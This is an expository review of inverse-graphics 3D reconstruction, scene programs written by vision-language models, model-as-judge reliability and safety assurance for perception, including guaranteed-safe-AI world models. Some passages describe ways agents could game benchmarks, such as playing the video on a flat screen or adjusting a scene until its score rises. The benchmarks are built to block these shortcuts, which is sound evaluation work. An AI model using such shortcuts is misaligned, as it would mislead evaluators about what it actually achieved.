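Infer3D, the 2026 system by Kiruga and colleagues, reconstructs an object or a room in three dimensions from one photograph. It falls between a learned density and an explicit scene model because its scene prior consists of neural networks, but it represents the camera's position and lens distortion explicitly.

Feedforward networks can quickly turn a photograph into a 3D scene, but they struggle when the photograph was taken from an unusual angle. Infer3D uses an image generator to draw the object from a familiar angle, such as a fire hydrant seen from the side. A second network, which never receives the photograph itself, converts that picture into a 3D scene, and a renderer shows the scene from the unusual angle. A search adjusts the generator's settings and the camera until the rendering matches the photograph.

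The program starts with 600 combinations, pairing each of 30 camera rotations with each of 20 generator settings. It improves them by gradient descent and discards the worst, keeping 32 after the first few steps, then 10 and finally 5. A full run takes 783 steps, or about 2.8 minutes.

Kiruga and colleagues judged the results by rendering each scene from other viewpoints and comparing the renderings with the correct images. Scores are in decibels, and a score 3 dB higher means roughly half the squared error. The feedforward system is Splatter Image in the first two rows and CATSplat in the third.

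| Test | Familiar: feedforward | Familiar: Infer3D | Unfamiliar: feedforward | Unfamiliar: Infer3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire hydrants, new viewpoints | 21.48 | 20.55 | 15.73 | 18.46 |
| Synthetic objects, random rotations | 24.27 | 21.61 | 18.12 | 20.67 |
| Property videos, simulated fisheye lens | 25.41 | 24.03 | 16.25 | 23.33 |

Infer3D did better than the feedforward network on every unfamiliar input and worse on every familiar one. For familiar hydrants, it trailed by 5.7 dB at viewpoints close to the photograph's but by only 0.9 dB at viewpoints that showed mostly parts hidden in the photograph. Unlike Infer3D, a feedforward network can copy the visible parts of the photograph into nearby views.

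The fisheye result is the strongest. CATSplat reconstructed the lens distortion as curved walls. Correcting the image first with a standard lens formula and the true focal lengths raised CATSplat's score to 19.24 dB, still about 4 dB below Infer3D, which estimated the distortion during its search. This is the advantage one would hope for from an explicit model of image formation, although the distortions were simulated.

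The hydrant comparison favors Infer3D, because its search also used the object's true depth map to fix the object's scale. Infer3D scored 17.45 in a separate test without depth, so it would still have beaten the feedforward network's 15.73, but by a smaller margin.

To test performance on unfamiliar textures and lighting, the team trained on synthetic cars and tested on real ones. In this test, Infer3D compares learned features and depth instead of pixels. Its average shape error was 0.131, compared with 0.219 for Splatter Image. When the team retrained Splatter Image to use the same kind of features and estimated depth, its error fell to 0.152. About three-quarters of the original gap came from the features and depth, and about a quarter from the search.

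Inverting a generative model was not enough by itself to handle unfamiliar images well. On synthetic cars seen from random directions, Infer3D scored 20.29 dB, while two earlier systems that also invert generative models scored 14.30 and 15.23 dB. Even when given the true camera position, the earlier systems scored below 18 dB. Both refine a single initial guess, which tends to be bad when the image is unfamiliar. Switching off camera refinement lowered Infer3D's score by 3.10 dB, and switching off refinement of the generator's settings lowered it by 2.27 dB.

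Simply fitting a network to the photograph does not help either. When the team adjusted Splatter Image's weights to match each unusual hydrant photograph, its score fell from 15.73 to 12.41. The network was too loosely constrained, like the NeRF with the spherical bulldozer.

Infer3D also has a quick test for which photographs need the slow search. It encodes the photograph, redraws it once with the generator and measures the difference, which takes about 0.3 seconds. If the difference is large, the photograph is probably unfamiliar. The standard measure of such a test is the chance that a random unfamiliar input gives a larger difference than a random familiar one, where guessing would score 0.5. Infer3D scored 0.961 for vases, 0.972 for hydrants and 0.997 for the property videos.

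An alternative is to render the feedforward network's reconstruction and compare it with the photograph. This comparison scored only 0.554 to 0.748, because the network tends to copy the photograph into its reconstruction, so the rendering matches even when the shape is wrong. Reconstruction error is useful only if the system cannot reproduce an unfamiliar image by copying it.

If a tenth of the hydrant photographs were unfamiliar, sending only the suspicious ones to the search gave an average of 21.16 dB and took an average of 19 seconds. The feedforward network alone averaged 20.91 dB, and the search alone averaged 20.34 dB. If only 1% were unfamiliar, the gain over the feedforward network was 0.03 dB, though averages reveal little about how bad the rare failures would have been.

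Kiruga and colleagues set the detector's threshold using five familiar and five unfamiliar objects, so they already had examples of the kind of unfamiliarity they wanted to detect. The reported detection scores cover only changes of camera and lens, so they don't show how the detector would respond to a new kind of object or to an image altered to deceive it. If the generator can redraw such an image well, the image goes to the fast network without any search.

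## Scene programs written by vision-language models

Infer3D can reconstruct only what its generator can draw, whereas Blender can draw almost anything that someone can describe in code. In 2025 and 2026, several groups used vision-language models, which are neural networks that take images and text as input and produce text, to write that code. In these systems, the model writes a program that builds the scene in a photograph, runs it in a graphics engine, compares the rendering with the photograph and revises the program.

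Programs written by vision-language models make no random choices, unlike the probabilistic programs of 2013 and 2015. For example, a program might set the height of a ball to 0.75. Each program describes one scene, so it is a scene hypothesis and not a generative model.

### One round of the loop

Yin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-as-Inverse-Graphics Agent via Interleaved Multimodal Reasoning*, present a system called VIGA, which starts with a photograph and an empty Blender scene. Each round goes roughly like this:

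1. The model plans what to build or change. At the start, it describes the whole scene, with dimensions in metres.
2. It lists the lines of code it wants to change, then writes out the complete program.
3. Blender runs the program and returns either an error message or a rendering.
4. The same model, now with instructions to act as an inspector, compares the rendering with the photograph. It can move the camera, zoom in, hide objects and look up scene data, but it can't edit the scene. It describes the differences in words and suggests edits, such as moving a desk 0.3 m in a certain direction.
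5. The system stores the program and the comments, drops the oldest rounds from its memory and starts again.

In one example, a basketball overlaps a table. The model has already tried heights of 0.8 and 0.7, and because its memory contains both attempts, it can choose 0.75.

The loop ends when the model finds nothing left to fix or reaches the limit of ten rounds in the benchmark tests and 100 in the longer demonstrations. The team can also have the model write several versions of an edit and keep the one with the best CLIP score, which a separate neural network computes by comparing the content of two images. All other comparisons with the photograph are in words.

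A vision-language model can add a missing chair or swap two objects in a single edit. Gradient descent can't make such changes, and MCMC can make them only if its designer anticipated the move. But the model's search has no acceptance rule, so the model can undo an edit that made the scene worse only if it detects the error.

Moving the camera also helps the inspector find errors, such as a ball that has sunk into the table, which is visible from the side. But the inspector has no photograph taken from the side to compare with, so the extra views can test whether the reconstruction is coherent but not whether it is correct.

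### Building in stages

He and colleagues argue that a loop like VIGA's makes the model solve too much at once, since an error in the lighting, for example, can hide an error in the shape. Their system first lists the objects and their parts, builds four rough versions of the scene and picks the most complete. It then works through geometry, materials, layout and lighting in that order, with up to five rounds for geometry, three each for materials and layout, and two for lighting. Claude Opus 4.7 acts as both builder and inspector. The inspector has to write a checklist and approve the stage once the builder has met it, because free-form criticism was inconsistent from one attempt to the next.

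The staged version beat VIGA on five of six similarity measures when both systems used the same model on images of seven synthetic scenes. Its average pixel score was 13.58 dB, compared with 12.33 dB for VIGA without its specialist 3D tools and 11.18 dB with them. The typical error at each pixel is about 21% of the full brightness range at 13.58 dB and about 24% at 12.33 dB, so neither system came close to reproducing the images. Where a true 3D model was available, the team aligned each reconstruction to it before scoring, using whichever of two methods fitted better. One method can bend a shape as well as move it, so the scores may not reflect some errors of shape.

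One test image shows a basket of breadsticks that are mostly hidden. The system filled the basket with round loaves, which fit the visible outline equally well, and the finished program does not mark them as a guess. He and colleagues also acknowledge that mistakes in an early stage can persist because later stages build on them and cannot easily correct them.

### Simple objects with known positions

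Synthetic scenes make it possible to measure such errors. *IR3D-Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 vision-language models on CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated images that each contain three to ten simple objects, such as spheres and cylinders. Given an image and the exact camera settings, each model had one attempt to list every object's position, shape, colour, size and material, and Blender rendered the result. A few models failed to produce a valid list.

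In the table, "attributes" measures how similar the words for colour, size, material and shape are to the correct ones, out of 100. "Relations" is the share of correct relations such as "left of" and "behind". "Overlap" is the area shared by the objects' outlines in the two images, divided by their combined area. The last column is GPT-4o's rating of the layout, from 0 to 5.

| Model | Object count | Attributes | Relations | Overlap | Layout rating |
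|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 93.1 | 0.55 | 0.11 | 2.05 |
| InternVL3-38B | 1.00 | 99.5 | 0.42 | 0.07 | 2.22 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 1.00 | 99.8 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 2.20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.93 | 96.4 | 0.38 | 0.09 | 2.10 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 94.2 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 1.94 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 0.80 | 87.1 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 1.01 |

Most models could identify the objects in the picture but not their exact positions. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro got more than half of the relations right, and no model averaged more than 0.11 for overlap. The attribute scores are somewhat inflated, because the benchmark uses those same attributes to match listed objects to real ones.

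GPT-4o's ratings don't match the measurements closely. It received the true scene and the reconstruction as structured data, yet it rated InternVL3-38B's layouts above those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which got many more relations right. The two sets of data use different coordinate systems, which may have skewed its ratings.

Liu and colleagues also let GPT-4o revise its scenes, and after ten rounds they looked about as good as Gemini 2.5 Pro's single attempt. Liu and colleagues concluded that the main limit was visual precision rather than coding, since a model that can't see a small difference between two images soon stops improving.

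### Moving scenes with ground truth

Much stronger models were available by October 2026, when *4DCodeBench* (Shen, Kovačič and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 entrants, including GPT-6 Astra at three levels of reasoning effort, on moving scenes. Its 200 videos show events such as collisions, pouring liquids and tearing bread. Half are real, and the rest come from physics simulations, which provide the true shape and position of everything in every frame.

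Each entrant received only the video and a standard set of instructions, and had to submit a program that rebuilds and renders the whole scene without access to the video. The rules also forbid copying pixels from the video into the scene. Otherwise, an entrant could match every pixel by playing the video on a flat screen in front of the camera, while getting the entire 3D scene wrong.

| Entrant | Appearance | 3D shape, first frame | 3D paths | 3D speed | Overall |
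|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low effort | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
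| Gemma-4 31B | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.19 |

The overall score also includes measures of depth and motion within the image. The appearance score compares features that a neural network computes from each frame, so it is more forgiving than a pixel-by-pixel comparison. It covers all 200 scenes, while the 3D scores cover only the simulated ones.

An auditor who watched only the rendered video would often miss errors in the motion, because reconstructions that look equally good can differ in how accurately objects move in 3D. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at low effort have the same appearance score, but they score 0.68 and 0.53 for 3D speed. Within a scene, rankings of the reconstructions by appearance and by where the moving objects are in the image agree fairly well, with a correlation of 0.76. A ranking by 3D paths has a correlation of only 0.39 to 0.50 with rankings by the other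 measures.

Even the 3D scores don't measure absolute size or distance, which matter to a robot. Before scoring, the testers shift, rotate and rescale each reconstruction to fit the true scene, because weaker models often make mistakes with the camera. A reconstruction in which everything is ten times too big and ten times too far away could therefore get a perfect score, so the scores can't distinguish the toy bear at 2 m from the real bear at 20 m.

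The simulated scenes may also be easier than the real ones. On yes-or-no questions about what happens in the reconstruction, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 88% on simulated scenes and 78% on real ones, and GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort scored 90% and 85%. All these agents are slow. The 3,600 runs took 5,983 hours, or about 1.7 hours each.

The programs show how each agent produced the motion. About two-thirds use a formula that prescribes where things go, while 19% contain their own physical simulation. For the tearing bread, Claude Fable 5.1 simulated a material that breaks under strain, and GPT-6 Astra moved a tear along the loaf by formula. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that prescribed motion can score highly. *Coding the Visual World* (2026), which had models write simulations from single photographs, found that such shortcuts, like drawing a standing wave directly from sine functions, often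 look more like the photograph than a proper simulation does. But a formula fitted to one video gives a robot little help in predicting what would happen if it pulled the bread in another direction. One way to expose the difference is to hold back part of the video. In *MPMWorlds* (2026), a model writes a simulation from the first frames, and the testers run it to predict the rest.

### What the program leaves out

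An auditor can find the line of a scene program that sets a ball's height, rerun the program, and compare the render with the photograph. They can also change that line and render the alternative. With the staged system of He and colleagues, they can inspect the scene after each stage to find where an error entered.

However, neither VIGA nor the staged system specifies a prior or a noise model. The model's assumptions about what a basket holds are somewhere in its weights, and nobody can look up the odds it assigned to loaves over breadsticks. Without a noise model, nobody can calculate whether the remaining differences from the photograph are small enough to accept. Neither system can compute a posterior without a prior and a likelihood, so the scene comes without a probability or a list of alternatives.

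Although the program reproduces the same scene each time it runs, the agent may produce a different scene if rerun. The variation between the agent's runs may not be a reliable substitute for a posterior. In *Phys2Real* (2025), researchers asked GPT-5 several times to estimate an object's centre of mass from photographs. They found that the spread of the answers could be a poor guide to the error, because the model may be confidently wrong, so they used its stated uncertainty instead.

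### A score and a verdict

A numerical score comes from a fixed formula, so two auditors with the same images get the same number. A verdict is a vision-language model's statement that two images match, or that one reconstruction is better than another. Verdicts can allow for differences that a simple formula can't. In VIGA's benchmark, some target images are in a different artistic style or have arrows drawn on them, and a pixel score would penalise a correct scene for either difference.

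But a model's verdict can change when the same two reconstructions are shown in a different order. *LEGO-Anything* (2026) had six models judge pairs of reconstructions and showed each model 36 pairs in reversed order. Depending on the model, the choice stayed the same for 69% to 100% of the pairs when the question was about the reconstruction, and for 61% to 83% when it was about appearance. Random choices would stay the same for about 50%.

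The best evidence for model judges comes from Shen and colleagues. Their judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, agreed with people on 89.3% of 916 comparisons, close to the 92.1% agreement between people. That is good enough to rank models, but agreement was near chance when two models were closely matched. This is a problem for an agent that revises its own scene, because it mostly compares versions that differ only slightly. The people also judged from the videos, so agreement with them doesn't establish that the 3D scene is right.

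Measured error and a model's ratings sometimes favor different systems. In one test by Yin and colleagues, systems had to move the camera to match a target image. With GPT-4o as the builder and one candidate per step, VIGA had a lower pixel error than an earlier system, BlenderAlchemy (8.56 compared with 10.62). But GPT-4o, which was also the judge, rated BlenderAlchemy higher (1.75 compared with 1.44 out of 5). A program that can inspect the actual state tends to judge better than a model. On 120 computer-use tasks in *OpenComputer* (2026), a hard-coded check matched human judgments on 113, while a model judge matched them on 95.

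Using one model as both author and critic also means that the critic can miss the author's errors. A model that can't detect that a lamp leans by 5 degrees will build it upright and then approve it. VIGA's inspector also receives the plan and the earlier code edits, so its judgment isn't independent of them. More computation can help, and *BlenderGym* (2025) found that it improved both the judge and the builder. Comparing the scene with measured depth would be a more independent check.

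*Beyond Appearance* (2026) uses a fixed formula to measure a scene's errors in outlines, depth, surface orientation, albedo, shading and overall colour, and takes their weighted average. A vision-language model then suggests what might have caused the errors. An auditor can recompute the average without relying on these suggestions. But the average isn't a likelihood, because it doesn't account for how large an error the sensor or renderer usually makes. The difference between a scene with an average error of 0.2 and one with 0.3 therefore can't be converted into odds.

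A score is also weaker evidence if the agent can adjust its scene until the score improves. *BVB* (2026), in which agents rebuild indoor videos in Blender, therefore scores only the finished file. *SceneActBench* (2026) similarly uses its hidden 3D ground truth only for scoring.

### Adding a prior and a likelihood

A designer could add probabilities and still use the vision-language model. The model would write the structure of the scene, such as a ball on a table, but leave the ball's size and position as random choices with stated priors. The rest would work as in Picture, where a researcher wrote the scene models.

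Such a system could report both loaves and breadsticks, in proportions set mainly by a written prior.

The noise model would need care. For example, two greyscale renderings of 100 by 100 pixels might have pixel scores of 13.58 dB and 12.33 dB, the averages for the staged system and VIGA. If the model treats the pixels as independent, with Gaussian noise whose variance equals the better rendering's mean squared error, that rendering's log-likelihood is higher by about 1,700 nats. The system would then be practically certain of the better rendering's scene over the other, even though that rendering's pixels are typically off by about a fifth of the brightness range.

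Comparing scenes with different structures is harder because the q terms in the acceptance rule require the probability that the vision-language model would propose a given scene. Many different programs can draw the same scene, so this probability is hard to calculate.

Some recent systems include parts of this, but none of the following scores a complete model-written scene against an image. *Training-free Generation of Temporally Consistent Rewards from VLMs* (2025) uses a particle filter to track a robot's progress through a task. A vision-language model writes functions that list where an object, such as a red cube, could be before and after a step is complete. The filter weights each possibility by the distance between those positions and the observed one. This observation model is readable, but the distances it uses are not calibrated probabilities.

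*Probabilistic Physics Digital Twin for Human-Robot Interaction* (Hu, Chandirasekar and colleagues, 2026) deals with properties that a photograph hardly reveals, such as mass and friction. A vision-language model estimates each property, and its confidence sets the width of the probability distribution around that estimate. The system then simulates an action many times with values drawn from these distributions, which can show that a stack would topple under some plausible values and not under others. Hu and colleagues give Bayes' rule for updating the distributions after the robot acts, but they have not implemented the update. Their controlled tests used preset values instead of the model's estimates, so they don't show how good the model's priors are.

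The most complete example lies outside vision. In *Program Synthesis for Simulation-Based Inference* (2026), a language model reads a description of a problem and writes several simulators, each with a prior over its parameters. The method discards programs that fail to run properly, then computes a joint posterior:

p(M, θ | x) = p(θ | x, M) × p(M | x)

Here M is a simulator, θ its parameters and x the observed data. The last term is the probability of each simulator given the data, so an auditor can see how strongly the evidence favours one simulator over another. The auditor can also write a simulator that the language model missed and check whether it receives most of the probability.

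## From prediction error to a safety argument

An engineer who wants to prove that a car will stop in time needs a model of the road ahead, but the model doesn't have to be right in every detail. Jha and colleagues ask for one that is "safely approximate", which means that any action that is safe in the model is also safe in the world:

safe(a, model) ⇒ safe(a, world), for every action a

The reverse need not be true. Suppose a car needs 15 m to stop and there is a wall 20 m ahead. A model that places the wall at 17 m is wrong, but it only makes the car brake earlier than necessary. A model that places the wall at 24 m would let the car travel 9 m before braking, and the car would hit the wall.

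Designers can therefore add some errors on purpose. If a truck blocks the view, Jha and colleagues suggest adding a low-probability "ghost" vehicle behind it, so that the car chooses a speed that is safe whether or not the vehicle exists. Once the truck moves, the sensors show whether a vehicle is there.

A model that is too cautious is useless. If it fills every lane with obstacles, it satisfies the definition because it rules out every action, including the unsafe ones. But the car still has to do something, and braking hard in front of a lorry could be the worst choice. A safety case therefore also needs evidence that the model usually leaves the car a safe option.

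Acting on only the most probable scene is often unsafe, because the second most probable scene may be more dangerous. *A Safety Assurable Human-Inspired Perception Architecture* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2022) describes a remedy for classification. In its example, a classifier sees a person walking a bicycle and assigns probabilities of 55% to cyclist, 40% to pedestrian and 5% to car, so the top label is wrong. But the smallest set of labels whose probabilities total at least 95% contains both cyclist and pedestrian. If the probabilities are accurate, an action that is safe for both is safe at least 95% of the time. An inverse-graphics system could apply the same rule to its posterior over scenes. However, a car would need a threshold far above 95%, which can require a larger set and leave fewer actions that are safe for everything in it, perhaps none. The rule also gives no protection against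 an object missing from the possibilities the system considers.

### Predicting what the sensors will find

Conventional software can check whether a planned action is safe in a given model, for example by considering every move that other road users could make. Jha and colleagues therefore treat the accuracy of the model as the central problem. They don't expect road tests alone to solve it, and cite a RAND study that estimated this would take hundreds of millions to tens of billions of miles.

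Most perception software builds its model from the latest sensor data and makes little use of what the model already contains. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving car struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. Over the following seconds the software classified her as a vehicle, as "other" and as a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it disregarded her earlier positions when predicting her path, so it never established where she was heading.

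Jha and colleagues would reverse the flow of information. Their loop runs roughly as follows:

1. The system moves its model forward to the time of the next frame. A van that was 30 m ahead and pulling away might now be 31 m ahead.
2. It predicts what each sensor's software should find, and where.
3. The software searches there first and returns the difference between the prediction and what it found.
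4. A small difference counts as confirmation and leads to a small correction. A large one counts as "surprise", and a slower reasoning layer takes over.

They compare this loop to a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a quantity through noisy measurements. For a single distance, the filter's correction is:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction), where K = σ_p² / (σ_p² + σ_m²)

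Here σ_p is the uncertainty of the prediction and σ_m that of the measurement. If the model predicts 20 m with an uncertainty of 0.5 m, and a sensor with an uncertainty of 1 m returns 21 m, K is 0.2 and the new estimate is 20.2 m. The prediction and measurement should typically differ by about 1.1 m, so a difference of 1 m is normal. A reading of 26 m would differ from the prediction by 6 m, more than five times the typical difference. As with any residual, the threshold for a large difference depends on the noise model.

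Prediction error can reveal a hazard that the detector fails to recognise. If an overturned truck blocks the road and the detector has never learned what one looks like, the truck still hides cars that the model predicted would be visible.

The system can then adjust its sensors, its model or the world. If a single radar briefly disagrees with everything else, Jha and colleagues would attribute this to something like a stray reflection and have the system ignore that radar for a few frames. If many sensors disagree with the prediction, the world has probably changed, so the model has to change too. If the sun is dazzling the cameras, the car can move into the shade of a truck.

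Ignoring a sensor is risky. If a pedestrian steps into the road and only one sensor detects her at first, a car travelling at 50 km/h gets 4.2 m closer to her while ignoring that sensor for three frames, at ten frames a second.

The reasoning layer can also make the model less safe, a risk that Jha and colleagues seem to overlook. They argue that all its inferences make the model more cautious, so mistakes in them can't reduce safety. This is true of ghosts, but not of their example in which a detector that has been reporting a van on a freeway now reports a bicycle. Bicycles are illegal there, so the reasoning layer infers that the object is a van with a bicycle painted on its rear doors. If a cyclist is in fact riding there illegally, the model now contains a van instead of a slow and vulnerable person, and the planner predicts that the van will move at freeway speed.

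### A system blind to red cars

The safety argument requires small prediction errors to mean that the model approximates the world closely enough to be safe. Jha and colleagues identify the main hazard, which is that the model can copy the detector's mistakes, leaving no prediction error to reveal them. If the detector can't detect red cars, the model leaves them out too, and the prediction error stays at zero until the vehicle hits one. The same is true of a pedestrian whom the detector misses in every frame. If the detector places every object 3 m too far to the left, the model soon has the same offset and the prediction errors return to zero.

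Jha and colleagues call these faults systemic, meaning they affect a sizeable share of situations for a sizeable time, and want developers to eliminate them before the system goes on the road. They propose finding the faults in simulation. Testers build a virtual world, render it, feed the renderings to the perception software, and compare the model it constructs with the virtual world. The testers know where every virtual car is, so a missing red one is obvious. Jha and colleagues think a few million simulated miles, some of them in rain or fog, could provide reasonable assurance. That is far less than the RAND figures because this test isn't meant to find very rare failures.

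Testing in simulation can catch rare faults if the simulator is good. If a fault affects one object in 10,000, a test with 100,000 randomly chosen objects will miss it only about once in 22,000 attempts. But the test covers only objects that are in the simulator. If the simulator has no model of a polished steel tanker, a billion miles of testing won't show how the software handles one.

The renderings also have to trigger the same faults as real images. A detector might miss real red cars because of how their paint reflects a low sun, yet find every virtual red car because the simulator draws paint as a flat colour. Developers could check this by recreating some real, labelled scenes in the simulator and seeing whether the software makes the same mistakes on both versions.

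The simulator should also be independent of the system it tests. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, makes this point about any model used to evaluate another system. Independence matters particularly for inverse graphics, because the developers already have a renderer and may be tempted to make the test images with it. A test made that way, like simulation-based calibration, can't expose the renderer's own mistakes, such as drawing glass as an opaque surface.

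Comparing raw depth readings would reveal a missed red car as well as a missed pedestrian. A second kind of sensor, such as radar, offers another defence because radar doesn't respond to the colour of paint.

### The 2022 monitoring experiment

Jha and colleagues described their 2020 paper as purely conceptual, with no mathematics or case study. In 2022, Roy, Cobb, Jha and colleagues tested part of the idea in *Runtime Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks Using Top-Down Context Models*. They built a two-layer monitor that warns when a neural network's answer may be unreliable.

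The first layer uses the network's internal features and how much each feature contributed to the decision. For each class, it computes the average and spread of both from the training images. At run time, it measures how far a new image lies from these averages and raises an alarm if either distance is greater than it was for 95% of the training images.

In five tests with images from unfamiliar collections, Roy and colleagues set the threshold so that the monitor accepted 95% of familiar images. It then rejected between 84% and 98% of the unfamiliar ones. The best earlier method did worse in three tests, sometimes only slightly, and better in the other two. At ten images a second, a 5% false alarm rate means one false alarm every two seconds on average, which would be hard to accept in a car.

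The second layer uses context. It represents an image as a graph in which each object is a node. One network predicts an object's label from its own appearance and its neighbours' appearance, and another uses the neighbours' labels, positions and sizes. The monitor holds all the other labels fixed and computes the probability of the remaining one. To test it, the team made 106,060 images in which familiar objects, such as elephants, appear in odd surroundings.

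The detection score in the table works like the one for Infer3D's test of unfamiliar photographs: guessing would score 0.5 and perfect detection 1.

| Method | Detection score | Accuracy on ordinary objects | Accuracy on out-of-place objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence of the network | 0.043 | – | – |
| Appearance only | 0.589 | 77% | 69% |
| Appearance and context | 0.980 | 98% | 30% |

The score of 0.980 is impressive, but the gap between it and 0.043 is misleading. A score that far below 0.5 means the network was almost always more confident about the out-of-place objects than about the ordinary ones. Reversing the rule would have given a score of 0.957. The network's higher confidence about out-of-place objects may come from how the team made the images, and might not occur with real photographs of odd scenes.

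Context raised accuracy on ordinary objects by 21 percentage points but lowered it on out-of-place objects by 39. Roy and colleagues reasonably treat the low accuracy as consistent with the monitor's surprise. But an out-of-place object, such as an elephant on the road, may really be there, and the car then has to respond to it as well as flag the detection as unreliable.

The experiment doesn't address the red-car hazard, because an object that the detector misses has no node in the graph and so no label for the monitor to check. The companion paper, *Detecting out-of-context objects using contextual cues* (2022), says that better object detectors could improve the results. The monitor also doesn't render anything or predict the next frame, and the tests used still images. These tests support the claim that a model of context can detect odd combinations of objects, but they left the loop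 that Jha and colleagues proposed untested.

### Modest confidence and an emergency brake

Rushby, one of the three people behind the 2020 proposal, later assessed it less favorably. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) still call the architecture attractive, but they think it can justify only "modest confidence", which is not enough for systems meant to fail less than once in a billion demands.

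They propose to use it as the middle of three layers in a self-driving car: a primary AI system, a second AI system concerned only with safety, and an emergency brake that engineers build and verify by traditional methods. In one of their examples, the primary system classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency system, which can't identify the object, would slam on the brakes at the last moment. The middle layer can't identify the object either, but it responds earlier by changing lanes just in case. This layer is meant to make emergency stops rare, which requires only modest confidence.

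The failure rates of two systems can be multiplied only if their failures are independent. Bloomfield and Rushby say there is no feasible way to confirm independence, since some situations are hard for any system to interpret. If each system fails once in 10,000 demands and the failures are independent, both fail together once in 100 million demands. But if just 1% of the situations that make one fail also make the other fail, they fail together once in a million demands, a hundred times as often.

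A simple radar can support strong assurance for forward collisions on a highway, but emergency braking doesn't prevent every kind of accident. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which existing emergency brakes were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions and not at all effective against sideways collisions at intersections.

They call assured perception "a neglected topic". In *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024), a shorter paper, they call it the important long-term challenge and name predictive processing, the loop of prediction and correction, as a possible basis for assured perception. They consider proposals for guaranteed safe AI "speculative".

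### Proofs relative to a world model

In the best-known of those proposals, Dalrymple and colleagues want a system to come with a world model, a specification of the harm it must avoid, and a verifier that checks either a proof that it avoids that harm or a bound on the harm's probability. The world model should cover every relevant effect of the system's actions and, where feasible, err on the side of caution. This extends the idea of a safely approximate model from describing what is on the road now to predicting what will happen next.

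Their ranking of world models has six levels:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people can test against models from science |
| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law |
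| 5 | None, because the specification has to hold in every possible world |

Dalrymple and colleagues mention 3DP3 when discussing models that engineers write by hand, an approach they place at level 4 or 5. That level is generous for 3DP3 because its model lets solid objects overlap. They also cite Bayes3D, but for its search, which gradually refines a coarse 3D model.

Both systems estimate where things are, but a safety proof also requires predictions of what those things will do. Bloomfield and Rushby call the model of where things are the local model, and the model of how they behave the domain model. 3DP3 can locate a mug for a robot, but its model doesn't cover whether the mug will fall when the robot pushes it. Even a perfect inverse-graphics system would supply only part of the world model that the proof requires.

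For environments too complex to describe by hand, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write the probabilistic programs. People could read these programs, which might reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit them. Dalrymple and colleagues expect predictive accuracy to be a main difficulty. Vision-language models can already write detailed scene code in Blender, but these programs lack the priors and noise models that a probabilistic guarantee needs.

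One of their arguments for feasibility is that an AI system able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans would need an accurate model of the world, so accurate models must be possible. This is plausible, but the system's model might consist of billions of weights that nobody can read, which would put it at level 1.

*What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) explains why accuracy alone wouldn't be enough. A learned model may capture the correlation between poor visibility and collisions, but a safety engineer needs to know what happens to a particular car if visibility drops, and when the assumptions behind the safety case stop holding. With an explicit renderer, the engineer can answer part of this by adding fog to a scene, rendering it again and measuring how much the perception system's errors grow. The reliability of that measurement depends on how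 accurately the renderer simulates fog.

### How model errors add up

Every such proof depends on the world model. The bound that Dalrymple and colleagues propose, (1 − ε)ⁿ, allows for a chance ε of model error at each of n steps. For a car that takes ten steps a second, with ε at one in a million, the bound is about 96.5% over an hour and about 75% over an eight-hour day. To keep it at 99.9% for one hour, ε would have to be about one in 36 million.

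The formula treats every model error as a potential accident, though most would do no harm. It also takes ε as the chance of an error at a step given no earlier errors. If ε is only the overall error rate, the guaranteed lower bound is 1 − nε, which is 96.4% here, so the difference hardly matters at this scale.

It matters much more if errors come in runs. Suppose the model is wrong one step in a million on average, but each error lasts for 100 steps. A one-hour drive then has only about a 0.04% chance of containing an error, so the formula greatly overestimates that chance. But ε doesn't measure how long each error lasts, and an error that lasts ten seconds is more likely to cause a crash than one that lasts a tenth of a second. Blindness to red cars is the extreme case, because it lasts as long as a red car is in view.

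Measuring ε takes a lot of driving. To show with 95% confidence that it is below one in a million, testers need about three million independent steps without an error, or 83 hours at ten steps a second. To show that it is below one in 36 million, they need about 3,000 hours. The real figures would be many times higher because consecutive frames are nearly identical. Somebody also has to establish the true scene in every frame.

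Planning can also make prediction errors more dangerous. Wang and colleagues point out in their 2026 survey that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes a model predicts too optimistically. Suppose a planner compares 1,000 unsafe shortcuts, and the model has a one in 1,000 chance of wrongly classifying each as safe. If these errors are independent, there is a 63% chance that the model classifies at least one as safe, and a planner that minimises travel time will then choose an unsafe shortcut. The error rate measured in ordinary driving can therefore be much lower than the error rate in the situations the planner selects.

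### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

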